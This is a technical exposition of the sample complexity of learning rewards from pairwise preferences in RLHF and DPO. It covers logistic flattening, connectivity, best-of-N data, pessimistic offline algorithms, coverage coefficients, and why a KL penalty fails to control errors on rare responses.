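The reward function that misses excellent proofs has a squared error of 1 on about one pair in 500, so its squared errors sum to about 0.002n. At 95% confidence, the bound excludes it after about 200,000 comparisons with a thousand candidates, or about 340,000 with a million. Both figures far exceed the 5,500 comparisons that supply 11 votes. This is partly because the learner now has to tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 0, which is harder than getting a majority right, and has to avoid being misled about any other candidate. It is also because the constant in the bound is conservative.

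A neural network can represent infinitely many reward functions, so Zhao and colleagues replace N with a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class within a chosen tolerance. Its logarithm typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the bound would require billions of comparisons for a network with billions of parameters. The guarantee is useful mainly for showing how the requirement scales.

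Some dependence on log N is unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues construct a problem with M equally likely prompts and two responses to each. Either response may be the better one, so there are 2^M possible patterns, and a comparison on one prompt gives no information about the others. Any algorithm therefore needs a number of comparisons proportional to M, and so to the logarithm of the number of patterns. The same factor appears in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), which bounds the error of a learner that keeps collecting comparisons. Its bound after t rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the class size, divided by t − 1.

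### Why large reward gaps are hard to measure

The bound also contains 1/κ, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards because the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap z is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), or about exp(−z) when z is large.

| Reward gap | Win rate of the better response | Slope | 1/slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 22 |
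| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 405 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Raising the gap from 0 to 1 changes the win rate by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 6 changes it by only 0.4 points. In a thousand votes, the weaker response wins about seven times if the gap is 5 and two or three times if it is 6. Telling these two gaps apart therefore takes more than fifty times as many votes as telling 0 from 1.

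Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to this flattening. Labels allow a learner to estimate win rates, and for a small error

error in reward difference ≈ error in win rate / slope

If rewards can differ by as much as R_max, the slope can be as small as about exp(−R_max), and the worst-case conversion multiplies the error by about exp(R_max). Xiong and colleagues write this slope as 1/(2 + exp(−B) + exp(B)), which is exactly its value at a gap of B. Zhao and colleagues' sample sizes include a corresponding factor of exp(B), where B is the largest reward. Chen and colleagues show that an algorithm can avoid the exponential factor if it controls which responses annotators compare.

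A large reward gap between two responses makes it easier to learn which is better, since almost all voters prefer the same one. But it makes the size of the gap harder to measure, and the size matters under a KL penalty. With β = 0.1, an error of 1 in the reward difference changes the odds between the two responses under the resulting policy by a factor of about 22,000.

This problem especially affects rare responses. In data from the reference policy, 999 out of 1,000 responses paired with an excellent proof are flawed. Suppose one excellent proof has a reward 5 higher than the flawed ones and another has a reward 6 higher. Both win nearly every vote. A direct comparison, which the better proof would win 73% of the time, would help distinguish them, but it occurs at most once in a million pairs. Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of online methods that draw one response in each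 pair from the reference policy. They argue that the better response wins consistently even when it is far from the best available, so the label provides little information about how to improve it.

Small counts make this worse. If an excellent proof appears twice and wins both times, the likelihood increases with its estimated reward, so the estimate goes to the highest value the reward class allows. Yet even with a true reward gap of only 1, the proof would win both comparisons 53% of the time. A reward model fitted to a few appearances may therefore ignore the excellent proof or greatly overrate it.

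### Margin and connectivity

A learner ranks two responses correctly whenever its error in their reward difference is smaller than the true difference, called the margin. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) build a theory of sample complexity on this observation in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The largest possible error depends on the connectivity of the comparisons, which measures how well errors on the compared pairs limit errors on the responses that matter at test time.

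Connectivity λ is the smallest value of a ratio over all choices of candidate reward functions f and g. The numerator is the squared disagreement between their reward differences, averaged over the response pairs in the training data. The denominator is the variance of f − g over responses from a test distribution Q. If λ is small, two reward functions can nearly agree on every training comparison and still differ widely on the test responses.

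When each response has its own unrestricted score, λ corresponds to the Fiedler value of the graph in which responses are nodes and comparisons are links. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. It is zero if the graph is disconnected, because the comparisons then don't determine how the scores in one part relate to those in another.

In the running example, let f and g differ by 1 on excellent proofs and agree elsewhere. The numerator is 0.002, the share of training pairs with exactly one excellent proof. If the test distribution is the reference policy, the variance is 0.001 and the ratio is 2, so the dataset is well connected for judging that policy. If the test distribution is a trained policy that writes excellent proofs half the time, the variance is 0.25 and the ratio drops to 0.008, so the same dataset is badly connected for judging the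 trained policy.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a bound on ranking accuracy. For every threshold k > 0,

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D · (complexity term)/(k²λ)

Here D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the richness of the reward class and shrinks with more data. For typical classes it shrinks as 1/√n, slower than the 1/n rate that the maximum-likelihood bound gives for average squared error. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what affects accuracy than for estimating how many labels a developer should buy.

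The theory was tested on artificial data with 16 items and a small neural network as the true scoring function. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons. Another test varied how the losing responses were drawn. Choosing almost only very weak or very strong losers produced low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

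They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. Each model added a trainable linear layer to the same frozen language model. They evaluated all four on the same test set from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
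| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two safety-focused datasets, plausibly because its connectivity was much higher. Four datasets are too few to establish a relationship between connectivity and performance, though. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test set.

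### Choosing the best of several draws

To get more good responses into the data, a developer can draw N responses, pick the best one and pair it with another from the same batch. With p = 0.001 and N = 16, a batch contains an excellent proof 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary pair. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs, assuming that the best response is always picked correctly.

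Their cleanest result concerns a variant in which the losing response is a fresh, independent draw. The fitted reward then ranks all responses correctly, but its scale is an artefact of the procedure. If F(y) is the share of draws with a reward no higher than that of y, the fitted margin between y and y′ is

N · log[F(y)/F(y′)] + a term that stays bounded as N grows

An excellent proof has an F close to 1. Its margin over a median flawed proof grows by about 0.69 for each additional draw in the batch, but its margin over the best flawed proofs, which have an F of about 0.999, grows by only 0.001. Best-of-N data therefore do little to separate a rare excellent response from its nearest rivals unless N approaches 1/p. Pukdee and colleagues draw from this the design principle that the base distribution should place probability between the responses the reward model must tell apart. The growing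 margins also multiply the fitted reward gaps, so the same nominal β acts as a weaker KL penalty.

Larger batches reduce connectivity. The winners cluster near the top of the reward distribution, so the comparison graph resembles a star with the best responses at the centre, and the data contain few comparisons between mid-quality responses. The lower bound on connectivity falls exponentially with N. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that large batches work better for small datasets, where wide margins compensate for estimation error, and that small batches work better for large datasets.

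On artificial data with the independent variant, large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs upward N = 2 matched or beat larger values. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. The next experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and an existing reward model in place of human judges. In this setting, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. As the number of pairs grew, small N caught up with large N but did not overtake it.

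This fourfold reduction in pairs saves labour only if an annotator can pick the best of 16 responses at a glance, as may be possible with images. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so choosing 2,048 winners would take about 31,000 judgements, against 8,192 for the ordinary pairs. Pukdee and colleagues write that a tournament among N responses needs at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. The larger batches also needed twice as many generated responses.

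In further experiments they changed the base distribution itself. They accepted each draw with probability 0.2 regardless of its score, and otherwise only if the score fell in a chosen band covering 30% of responses. They then formed 512 pairs with N = 4 and trained a reward model. With the band at the top of the range, high-scoring responses rose from 30% to about 68% of the candidates. This lowered accuracy in all three domains:

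- On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns harmful answers, it hurt accuracy substantially, while adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it also lowered accuracy, and removing some middling responses helped.
- On UltraFeedback, adding responses from several bands between the middle and the top lowered accuracy, and removing them raised it.

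Too much enrichment does harm because a reward model learns from contrasts, and a dataset of mostly good responses has few contrasts with bad ones. Each result fits the principle about placing probability between the relevant responses, although the GSM8K result fits only with an explanation made after the fact. None of these experiments tested rare responses, since the top band held 30% of the original draws. A response with p = 0.001 needs some enrichment before the model can learn anything about it, but the results are a reason not to enrich the data so far that the weaker responses disappear.

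### What rankings cannot reveal

Every estimate of a reward gap so far has relied on noise in the labels. A 73% win rate indicates a gap of 1 only because people choose the worse response 27% of the time. If annotators always chose the better response, the excellent proof would win every vote whether its advantage was 0.1 or 10, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases from the rankings. Yet with β = 0.145, the regularised optimum would produce the proof 0.2% of the time if its advantage was 0.1 and almost always if it was 10.

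Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that rankings alone can leave a trained model far from the best achievable one. They treat a language model as a fixed set of m strategies, or "circuits", acquired in pretraining, and a rule that assigns a strategy to each query. Post-training changes only the rule, which cannot treat every query individually because the model maps many queries to the same internal representation. Even with access to unlimited, noiseless comparisons between the strategies on any query, for every pretrained model and every learning algorithm there is some utility function for which the best available rule earns at least order √m times the average utility of the learned one.

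The proof first divides the queries at random into about √m groups. Queries in group i rank strategy i first and the others in a fixed order. If there are many more queries than strategies and representations, some such division spreads every group almost evenly over the representations, however the model forms them. A query's representation then reveals almost nothing about its group. For each representation, the learned rule must use at least one group's top-ranked strategy with probability at most 1/√m. The adversary chooses utilities that agree with all the rankings but give queries in that group nearly all their utility from their top-ranked strategy, and give other queries nearly equal utility from every strategy. Choosing that group's top-ranked strategy would earn an average of about 1/√m, while the learned rule earns about 2/m.

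This is a worst case, with utilities chosen after the algorithm is fixed. It also assumes that post-training only selects among existing abilities, which researchers still debate. But the same failure can occur in ordinary tasks. Suppose a careful style of proof that rechecks each step scores 0.9 on each of two easy problems and 1 on a hard one, while a direct style scores 1 on each easy problem and 0 on the hard one. The direct style wins two of the three comparisons, although the careful style has the higher total, 2.8 against 2. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi looked for such a bias by generating two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions, only one of which backtracked to revise its own steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Comparisons could therefore discourage a useful habit, though human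 annotators might judge differently.

Noisy labels remove the obstacle only if the noise has the right form. The Bradley–Terry model used here has that form, because the only thing votes leave undetermined for each prompt is a constant that does not affect the choice of response. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi also consider a model where a response with utility u beats one with utility v with probability u/(u + v). Doubling every utility for a query leaves these probabilities unchanged, so we cannot learn from the votes which queries have the most at stake. The worst-case loss then grows to order m. They add that people usually cannot verify which noise model is correct.

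Cardinal information, meaning numbers that express how good a response is, can fill this gap. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory that numerical queries, in a quantity proportional to log² m, reduce the loss to a constant factor. Annotators could provide this information by flagging especially poor responses or stating how strongly they prefer one response to another. Developers could also tell them to declare a tie unless one response is much better, but this works only for tasks where a coarse notion of success is enough.

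## Guarantees for a fixed dataset

An offline learner estimates the reward of every response from a fixed dataset and returns a policy based on those estimates. The bounds on maximum likelihood limit the average error of these estimates over responses from the reference policy. An offline guarantee turns that into a limit on the shortfall, J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂), where π̂ is the returned policy and π_β is the regularised optimum. This limit depends on how well the data cover the responses where errors would increase the shortfall. From here on, the reference policy generates the data, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

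### Covering one policy or every policy

Underrating and overrating a response cause different kinds of damage. In the running example with β = 0.1, a learner that wrongly gives the excellent proof a reward of 0 returns the reference policy unchanged, and its shortfall is 0.31. On a prompt where every response has a reward of 0, the reference policy is already optimal. If the learner overrates a response with reference probability 0.001 by 1, the returned policy produces that response 96% of the time, and the shortfall is 0.64.

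Data that cover the optimal policy contain enough excellent proofs to keep the learner from underrating them. The learner may still overrate a rare response, because any rare response could be the overrated one and the optimal policy hardly uses most of them. Two coverage conditions formalise this difference. Single-policy coverage limits C, the coverage coefficient of the regularised optimum, which is the largest value of π_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). All-policy coverage limits C_all, the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the learner might return.

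For the prompt with equally bad responses, C is 1, but C_all is at least 957 if the learner might overrate the rare response. Song and colleagues use an intermediate condition that applies only to policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy.

These ratios treat every response separately. The coefficient of Zhao, Ye and colleagues also accounts for what can be learned about one response from another. It compares how far candidate reward functions can disagree on one response with how far they can disagree on typical ones. Its value at a single response is D²(x, y), and their all-policy coefficient is the largest D² over all responses. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead averages D² over responses drawn from the optimal policy, which gives a single-policy coefficient,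 D²_β.

If the reward functions in the running example distinguish only excellent from flawed proofs, D² is 1,000 for an excellent proof and about 1 for a flawed one. The all-policy coefficient is 1,000 at every penalty strength, while the single-policy coefficient is 8.3 at β = 0.5 and 957 at β = 0.1. Requiring only single-policy coverage therefore reduces the coefficient by a factor of 120 at β = 0.5, where the optimum seldom writes the excellent proof, but by only 4% at β = 0.1, where it nearly always does. The weaker condition still helps at β = 0.1 if the learner might overrate other, much rarer responses.

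Neither C nor D²_β bounds the other in general. Zhao, Ji and colleagues give an example with two common responses, each with one feature, and a rare response with both. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the reward of the rare response can be learned from the common ones. In this example, C can be arbitrarily large while D²_β stays below about 12. When responses share no features, D²_β can exceed C by a factor proportional to the number of responses.

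### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Earlier analyses treated the regularised problem much like ordinary reward maximisation. Write r̂ for the estimated reward. Since π̂ is optimal for r̂, the penalty terms drop out of the comparison between the two policies, leaving

shortfall ≤ (average of r − r̂ under π_β) + (average of r̂ − r under π̂)

Each average is at most C_all times the average absolute error under the reference policy. That error shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing the shortfall to ε takes on the order of C_all²/ε² samples.

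Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved the first 1/ε bound for the setting in which the learner makes one choice per prompt. They kept the penalty in the calculation. The reason it helps is visible in the identity from the start, that the shortfall equals β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β). Let e = r̂ − r be the error in the reward. The returned policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), which is the same as being proportional to π_β · exp(e/β). For any s between 0 and 1, let π_s be the policy proportional to π_β · exp(s·e/β), which includes only a fraction s of the error. Then, averaging over prompts,

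shortfall = η · ∫₀¹ s · (variance of e under π_s) ds

To prove this for one prompt, let K(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(s·e/β) under π_β. Its first and second derivatives are the mean and variance of e/β under π_s. The KL divergence of π̂ from π_β is K′(1) − K(1). The function s·K′(s) − K(s) is zero at s = 0 and has derivative s·K″(s), so the divergence is the integral of s·K″(s) from 0 to 1. Multiplying by β gives the formula.

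When the errors are small compared with β, all the policies π_s are close to π_β. The integral of s is ½, so

shortfall ≈ (η/2) · (variance of e under π_β)

The variance shrinks as 1/n, and the shortfall shrinks with it. At β = 0.145 the optimal policy produces the excellent proof half the time. Overrating the proof by 0.1 raises this to 67% and lowers the objective by 0.0081. Halving the error to 0.05 gives 59% and a shortfall of 0.0021, about a quarter as large. Small departures from the best policy lower the objective very little because it is flat at its maximum.

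Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to all the estimated rewards for a prompt, but this does not matter because the constant does not change the variance.

The small-error formula no longer holds once errors are comparable to β. With larger errors, the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the error, and the number of samples needed is again of order 1/ε². The faster rate therefore applies when the permitted shortfall ε is below about β.

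### The pessimistic algorithm KL-PCB

The exact formula contains the variance under every policy π_s on the path from π_β to π̂. If the learner has overrated a rare response, some of these policies produce it often, so single-policy coverage is not enough to control the variance. Zhao, Ji and colleagues solve this with pessimism, lowering the reward estimates until, with high probability, none exceeds the true reward.

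Every error e is then zero or negative. As s increases, π_s moves probability away from the responses with the largest underestimates, so the average of e² falls. Its derivative with respect to s is η times the covariance of e² and e, and this covariance cannot be positive when e is never positive. The average of e² is therefore largest at s = 0, where π_s is the optimal policy, and

shortfall ≤ η · (average of e² under π_β)

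Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a simple case with S prompts and A possible responses to each. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, learns from numerical scores, which may contain random noise, rather than from comparisons.

1. Count how many times, k(x, y), each response appears with each prompt.
2. Average the scores of each response. A response that never appears gets an average of 0.
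3. Subtract √(4 log(2SA/δ)/k(x, y)) from the average. For a response that never appears, subtract 1.
4. Multiply π_ref(y | x) by exp(η · lowered score), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every average differs from the true reward by at most its deduction, and no count is far below its expected value. The lowered score then never exceeds the true reward and is at most twice the deduction below it. Since a response's expected count is proportional to its reference probability, the average of e² under π_β is of order (1/n) times the sum of π_β/π_ref over all prompts and responses.

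The original version handles a general class of reward functions. It fits the scores by least squares and subtracts a multiple of D(x, y), the square root of D²(x, y). Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that on the order of η · D²_β · log N/ε samples are enough, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where N measures the size of the reward class.

Pessimism penalizes rare responses more than common ones. Suppose the simple version treats all excellent proofs as one response and all flawed proofs as another, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. After 24,000 scored samples, the data contain about 24 excellent proofs. The algorithm deducts 0.85 from their average score and only 0.03 from the flawed proofs' average. Even if both averages are exactly right, the returned policy writes an excellent proof 0.6% of the time, compared with 96% for the optimal policy. Raising that rate to 50% takes about 172,000 samples.

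If the data contain no excellent proofs, the algorithm makes such proofs rarer than they were before training. After 1,000 samples, all of them flawed, the returned policy writes an excellent proof about once in six million attempts. To guard against overrated responses, the algorithm treats every unfamiliar response as probably bad, including the good ones.

### How much data any offline method needs

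Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on C. In their hard case, each of S prompts has two responses. One has a reference probability of 1/C and a reward advantage over the other of log(C − 1)/η, plus or minus a small amount t. If t were zero, the optimal policy would produce this rare response half the time. The learner has to determine separately for each prompt whether t is added or subtracted.

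Only about n/(SC) samples per prompt show the rare response, so the learner cannot reliably detect a t below about √(SC/n). A wrong guess costs on the order of ηt² when ηt is small. Substituting the smallest detectable t gives an unavoidable shortfall of order ηSC/n. In terms of samples, any algorithm needs at least order

min{η/ε, 1/ε²} · C · log N

on the hardest problems, provided that ε is small enough and that C is between 2 and exp(η/4). Foster and colleagues had already shown that at least order C samples are necessary. The newer result shows that C multiplies the dependence on ε.

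Ji and colleagues come close to settling the question for the simple setting with S prompts and A responses. Their upper bounds for KL-PCB, ignoring logarithms, are:

| Penalty | Range | Shortfall after n scores | Scores needed for a shortfall of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | n above about η²SAC | ηSAC/n | ηSAC/ε |
| Weak | n below about η²SAC | √(SAC/n) | SAC/ε² |

Proven lower bounds match both rows up to logarithmic factors. Both formulas give a shortfall of β at the boundary, so the rate changes where ε equals β. "Strong" and "weak" are relative to the amount of data, because any fixed β above zero eventually falls in the strong range as n grows. The 1/(ε · max{ε, β}) rate for learning from a simulator changes at the same point.

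The factor A in the second row is surprising because the bound for ordinary reward maximisation, √(SC/n), does not include it. Ji and colleagues trace it to problems with many equally good responses. Suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly among A responses to a single prompt, and two-thirds of them are slightly worse than the rest. With a weak penalty, the regularised optimum spreads its probability over the better third, so C is only 3. But each response receives only n/A scores, so the learner cannot detect differences below about √(A/n). An ordinary reward maximiser may settle on a single good response, for which the coverage coefficient is A, so its bound already accounts for the number of responses through C.

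### A worst-case bound and a direct count

These bounds hold for the hardest problem with given values of S, A and C, and they can far exceed the number of samples needed for an easier one. Suppose one prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0, and β = ε = 0.1. Then the coverage coefficient is 957, and ηSAC/ε is about 96 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

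This figure is much looser than it needs to be, because the proof by Ji and colleagues first obtains the sum of π_β/π_ref over all responses and then replaces each ratio with the largest one, C. Here one ratio is 957 and the other 999 are each 0.043, so the sum is 1,000. Using the sum lowers the figure from 96 million to 100,000.

A direct count gives an even lower number. If each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 31 scores per response, or 31,000 in total, are enough for the best response to have the highest average with at least 95% probability. If the scores have no noise, 3,000 draws are enough to see the best response with 95% probability, and a single score gives its exact reward.

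The direct count applies to a learner that already knows the pattern of rewards and only has to find the best response. The general guarantee must also cover 1,000 unrelated rewards, each of which affects the optimal policy. Its proof also has large constants, and with them even the sharper sum would require more than a billion scores.

### What carries over to comparisons

The tabular results of Ji and colleagues are for numerical scores. For comparisons, Zhao, Ji and colleagues fit the reward by maximum likelihood, then apply the same kind of deduction. On the order of η · D²_β/ε comparisons are enough, ignoring logarithms, where D²_β is the version of D² that allows a constant shift for each prompt. The theorem also allows C in place of D²_β, but the printed proof ends with D²_β alone.

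The lower bound also carries over to comparisons. When the permitted shortfall ε is small, any algorithm needs at least order η · C · log N/ε comparisons in the worst case. For larger ε, the bound in the theorem has C²/ε², but the proof supports only C/ε². A random pair is about twice as likely as a single draw to contain the rare response, so rarity affects both kinds of feedback in much the same way. If rewards can range over an interval much wider than 1, comparisons also introduce the exponential factor that arises because the logistic curve flattens.

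The pessimistic deduction is difficult to compute for a large neural network because it requires finding, for each response, the two reward functions that disagree most about that response while nearly agreeing on the data. Standard RLHF skips the deduction and optimises the policy against the fitted reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* calls this greedy sampling and proves that it also achieves the 1/ε rate.

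The argument uses a limit that the penalty itself imposes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy that is optimal for some reward function,

exp(−η) ≤ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(η)

Every π_s on the path from π_β to π̂ has this form, so the variance of the error under any π_s is at most exp(η) times its variance under the reference policy, which can be bounded using the data. The shortfall is therefore at most (η/2) · exp(η) times the error's variance under the reference policy. This bound doesn't require pessimism, but it includes a factor exponential in η.

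The theorem in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has a larger factor. When the reference policy supplies both responses in each pair, it requires

n ≥ 6η · exp(2η + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε

With a thousand candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 176,000 comparisons at β = 0.5 and nearly 8 trillion at β = 0.1. The paper describes its requirement as single-policy coverage, but that policy is the reference policy, and the exponential factor accounts for its distance from the optimal policy.

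The bound allows for the worst possible overrating of a response so rare that the data hardly ever contain it, so it does not show that greedy sampling needs trillions of comparisons in practice. Still, it gives ordinary RLHF a useful guarantee of this kind only under a fairly strong penalty, where the optimal policy can raise the probability of rare responses only slightly. The argument also assumes that estimated rewards stay within a known range, but as Zhao, Ye and colleagues point out, the rewards implicit in a DPO policy have no such limit.

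### Circular preferences and multi-step problems

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* treats learning as a game between two policies, which allows the circular preferences that the Bradley–Terry model excludes. Each policy is rewarded for producing the response that people prefer and incurs a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. The target is the game's unique equilibrium, and the shortfall measures how much the returned policy loses to its strongest opponent. Greedy sampling still achieves a rate of 1/ε, where the previous bound was 1/ε². But the offline theorem now contains a factor of exp(8η), which is about 10³⁵ at β = 0.1. Ji and colleagues cite other work from 2026 that finds similar fast rates in competitive problems with several agents.

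Xie and colleagues analysed a multi-step extension, in which each token is a separate choice. Zhao, Ji and colleagues classify the result as a 1/ε² bound under all-policy coverage. The faster fixed-dataset rates above apply to a single choice per prompt.

### What a small shortfall can hide

The coverage coefficient has two upper limits:

C ≤ min{exp(η · R_max), 1/p}

where R_max is the largest reward, the smallest possible reward is 0, and p is the total reference probability of the responses with the highest reward. The exponential limit holds because the penalty lets no response's probability grow by more than that factor. The limit of 1/p holds because the optimum cannot give these responses more than all of the probability.

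At β = 0.5 and R_max = 1, the exponential limit is 7.4, even if the excellent proof has a reference probability of one in a billion. A sample size proportional to ηC/ε therefore stops growing as the proof becomes rarer. This happens because rare responses add little to the objective at this penalty strength, so it does not show that they are easy to learn.

The table shows what happens in the running example if a learner ignores its data and returns the reference policy. This policy has lower reward than the optimal policy but no KL penalty, so its shortfall is the difference in reward minus the optimal policy's KL penalty.

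| β | C | Reward given up | Penalty avoided | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 0.145 | 500 | 0.499 | 0.400 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 957 | 0.956 | 0.643 | 0.313 |

For the same ε, what a guarantee of ε-optimality requires of the learner can depend heavily on the KL penalty β. At β = 0.5, the reference policy is already ε-optimal for ε = 0.01, so a learner can meet the guarantee with no data and without learning anything about excellent proofs. At β = 0.1, the reference policy falls far short of the same guarantee.

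To guarantee that the learner improves on the reference policy in this example, ε must be smaller than the shortfall in the last column. At β = 0.5, that shortfall is about 2.2p when the proof is rare. Setting ε to this value in ηC/ε gives roughly 6,700 samples for a one-in-a-thousand proof and 6.7 million for a one-in-a-million proof, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of samples is again proportional to 1/p, but now because of ε rather than C.

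The same effect is more obvious with a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence. Zhao, Ji and colleagues define the divergence of π from π_ref as half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. They prove that with this penalty, order η · log N/ε samples are enough, without any coverage condition or pessimism. In their simulation with 100 possible responses and 20 features, poorer coverage consistently increased the shortfall under the KL penalty, but made almost no difference under the chi-squared penalty once there were enough samples.

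But the chi-squared optimum cannot raise any response's probability by more than a factor of 1 + η. At β = 0.1, it produces the excellent proof 1.1% of the time, compared with 96% for the KL optimum. Raising this to about 50% would take β = 0.002, or η = 500. The sample size no longer includes a coverage coefficient, but making the rare response common requires an η of the same order as 1/p.

Developers may care about the reward itself and use the penalty only to keep training stable. A regularised guarantee can serve that goal if β is small enough. Let the comparison policy write only excellent proofs, in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/p), so its regularised score is its reward minus β · log(1/p). The regularised optimum scores at least as well. If π̂ is within ε/2 of that optimum, then its average reward is within

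ε/2 + β · log(1/p)

of the comparison policy's, because removing the penalty from π̂'s score can only raise it. To make the total ε, set β = ε/(2 log(1/p)). For p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.0072.

At that setting, the permitted regularised shortfall of ε/2 is well above β, so the weak-penalty rate applies and the sample size again grows as 1/ε². No choice of β avoids this, since ordinary reward maximisation takes at least order 1/ε² samples in the worst case. The 1/ε rate therefore helps a developer who wants the regularised optimum itself, for example to preserve the reference policy's variety, but not one who wants the policy with the highest reward.

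## Why a KL penalty does not control errors on rare responses

A learned reward is most accurate on responses that the reference policy often produces. Developers use the KL penalty to keep the trained policy among those responses, but it often fails. As training continues, the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this effect, called reward over-optimisation, in 2023. It happens partly because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained and reference policies, while the effect of a reward error grows with the ratio itself.

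### A small divergence can hide a huge ratio

Song and colleagues point out that if a policy has a KL divergence of K from the reference policy and writes a response y with probability π(y), the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) can reach exp(K/π(y)). If K is 0.1 and the policy writes y 1% of the time, this is about 22,000. The exact maximum is about 60,000, so the policy can write a response once in a hundred attempts that the reference policy writes once in six million.

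The penalty also doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. A KL divergence of 2.76 nats is enough for a policy to write the excellent proof half the time. The same divergence is enough for it to write an equally rare flawed proof half the time instead, which could happen if the reward model overrates that proof.

### How DPO can fit the data and still fail

The three-response case described earlier, in which the reference policy never writes y₃, shows how little accuracy on the data guarantees. Song and colleagues assume that DPO learns the rewards of y₁ and y₂ almost perfectly. They even rule out the constant shift that comparisons cannot detect. Let the implicit reward of each covered response be too low by a small amount s. Since the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, plus a constant, each covered response then has probability

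π(y) = π_β(y) · exp(−s/β)

The optimal probabilities of y₁ and y₂ sum to one, so the policy's probabilities for them sum to exp(−s/β), and the remaining 1 − exp(−s/β) goes to y₃. With β = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the mean squared error on the covered responses is 0.0001, but the policy produces y₃ 9.5% of the time. With β = 0.01 and the same s, it produces y₃ 63% of the time. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

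The divergence is infinite only because the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in a million, producing y₃ 9.5% of the time would add only about 1.1 nats to the divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.11 at β = 0.1. The practical harm is that nearly a tenth of the outputs are responses that no annotator has compared with anything.

Reversing the order of the two policies in the KL divergence does not help. In another construction by Song and colleagues, a response has reference probability 1/m⁴ and DPO overestimates its reward by m. The mean squared error is 1/m², which vanishes as m grows, but the divergence with the reference policy first is at least about m/β − 4 log m. For m = 10 and β = 0.1, the error is 0.01, but the divergence exceeds 90 nats and the trained policy almost always writes this one response.

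Under all-policy coverage, DPO's shortfall is at most of order C_all · √v, where v is the mean squared error of the implicit reward under the reference policy. This bound doesn't apply to the three-response case, because C_all is infinite there.

### What RLHF gains from bounded rewards

RLHF samples from the policy during training and measures the KL divergence on those samples, so it detects a drift towards y₃. Song and colleagues turn this into a guarantee with two assumptions. The first is that every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′. The RLHF policy maximises the learned reward minus the penalty, so it scores at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. Therefore

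β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ (average learned reward under π̂) − (average learned reward under π_ref) ≤ 2R′

and the divergence is at most 2R′/β. The second assumption, KL-ball coverage, is that no policy within this distance of the reference policy has a probability ratio above some constant C_KL. The shortfall is then at most of order C_KL · √v.

Developers can enforce the first assumption by clipping or normalising the reward model's output, as many already do. DPO has no equivalent step for its unbounded implicit rewards.

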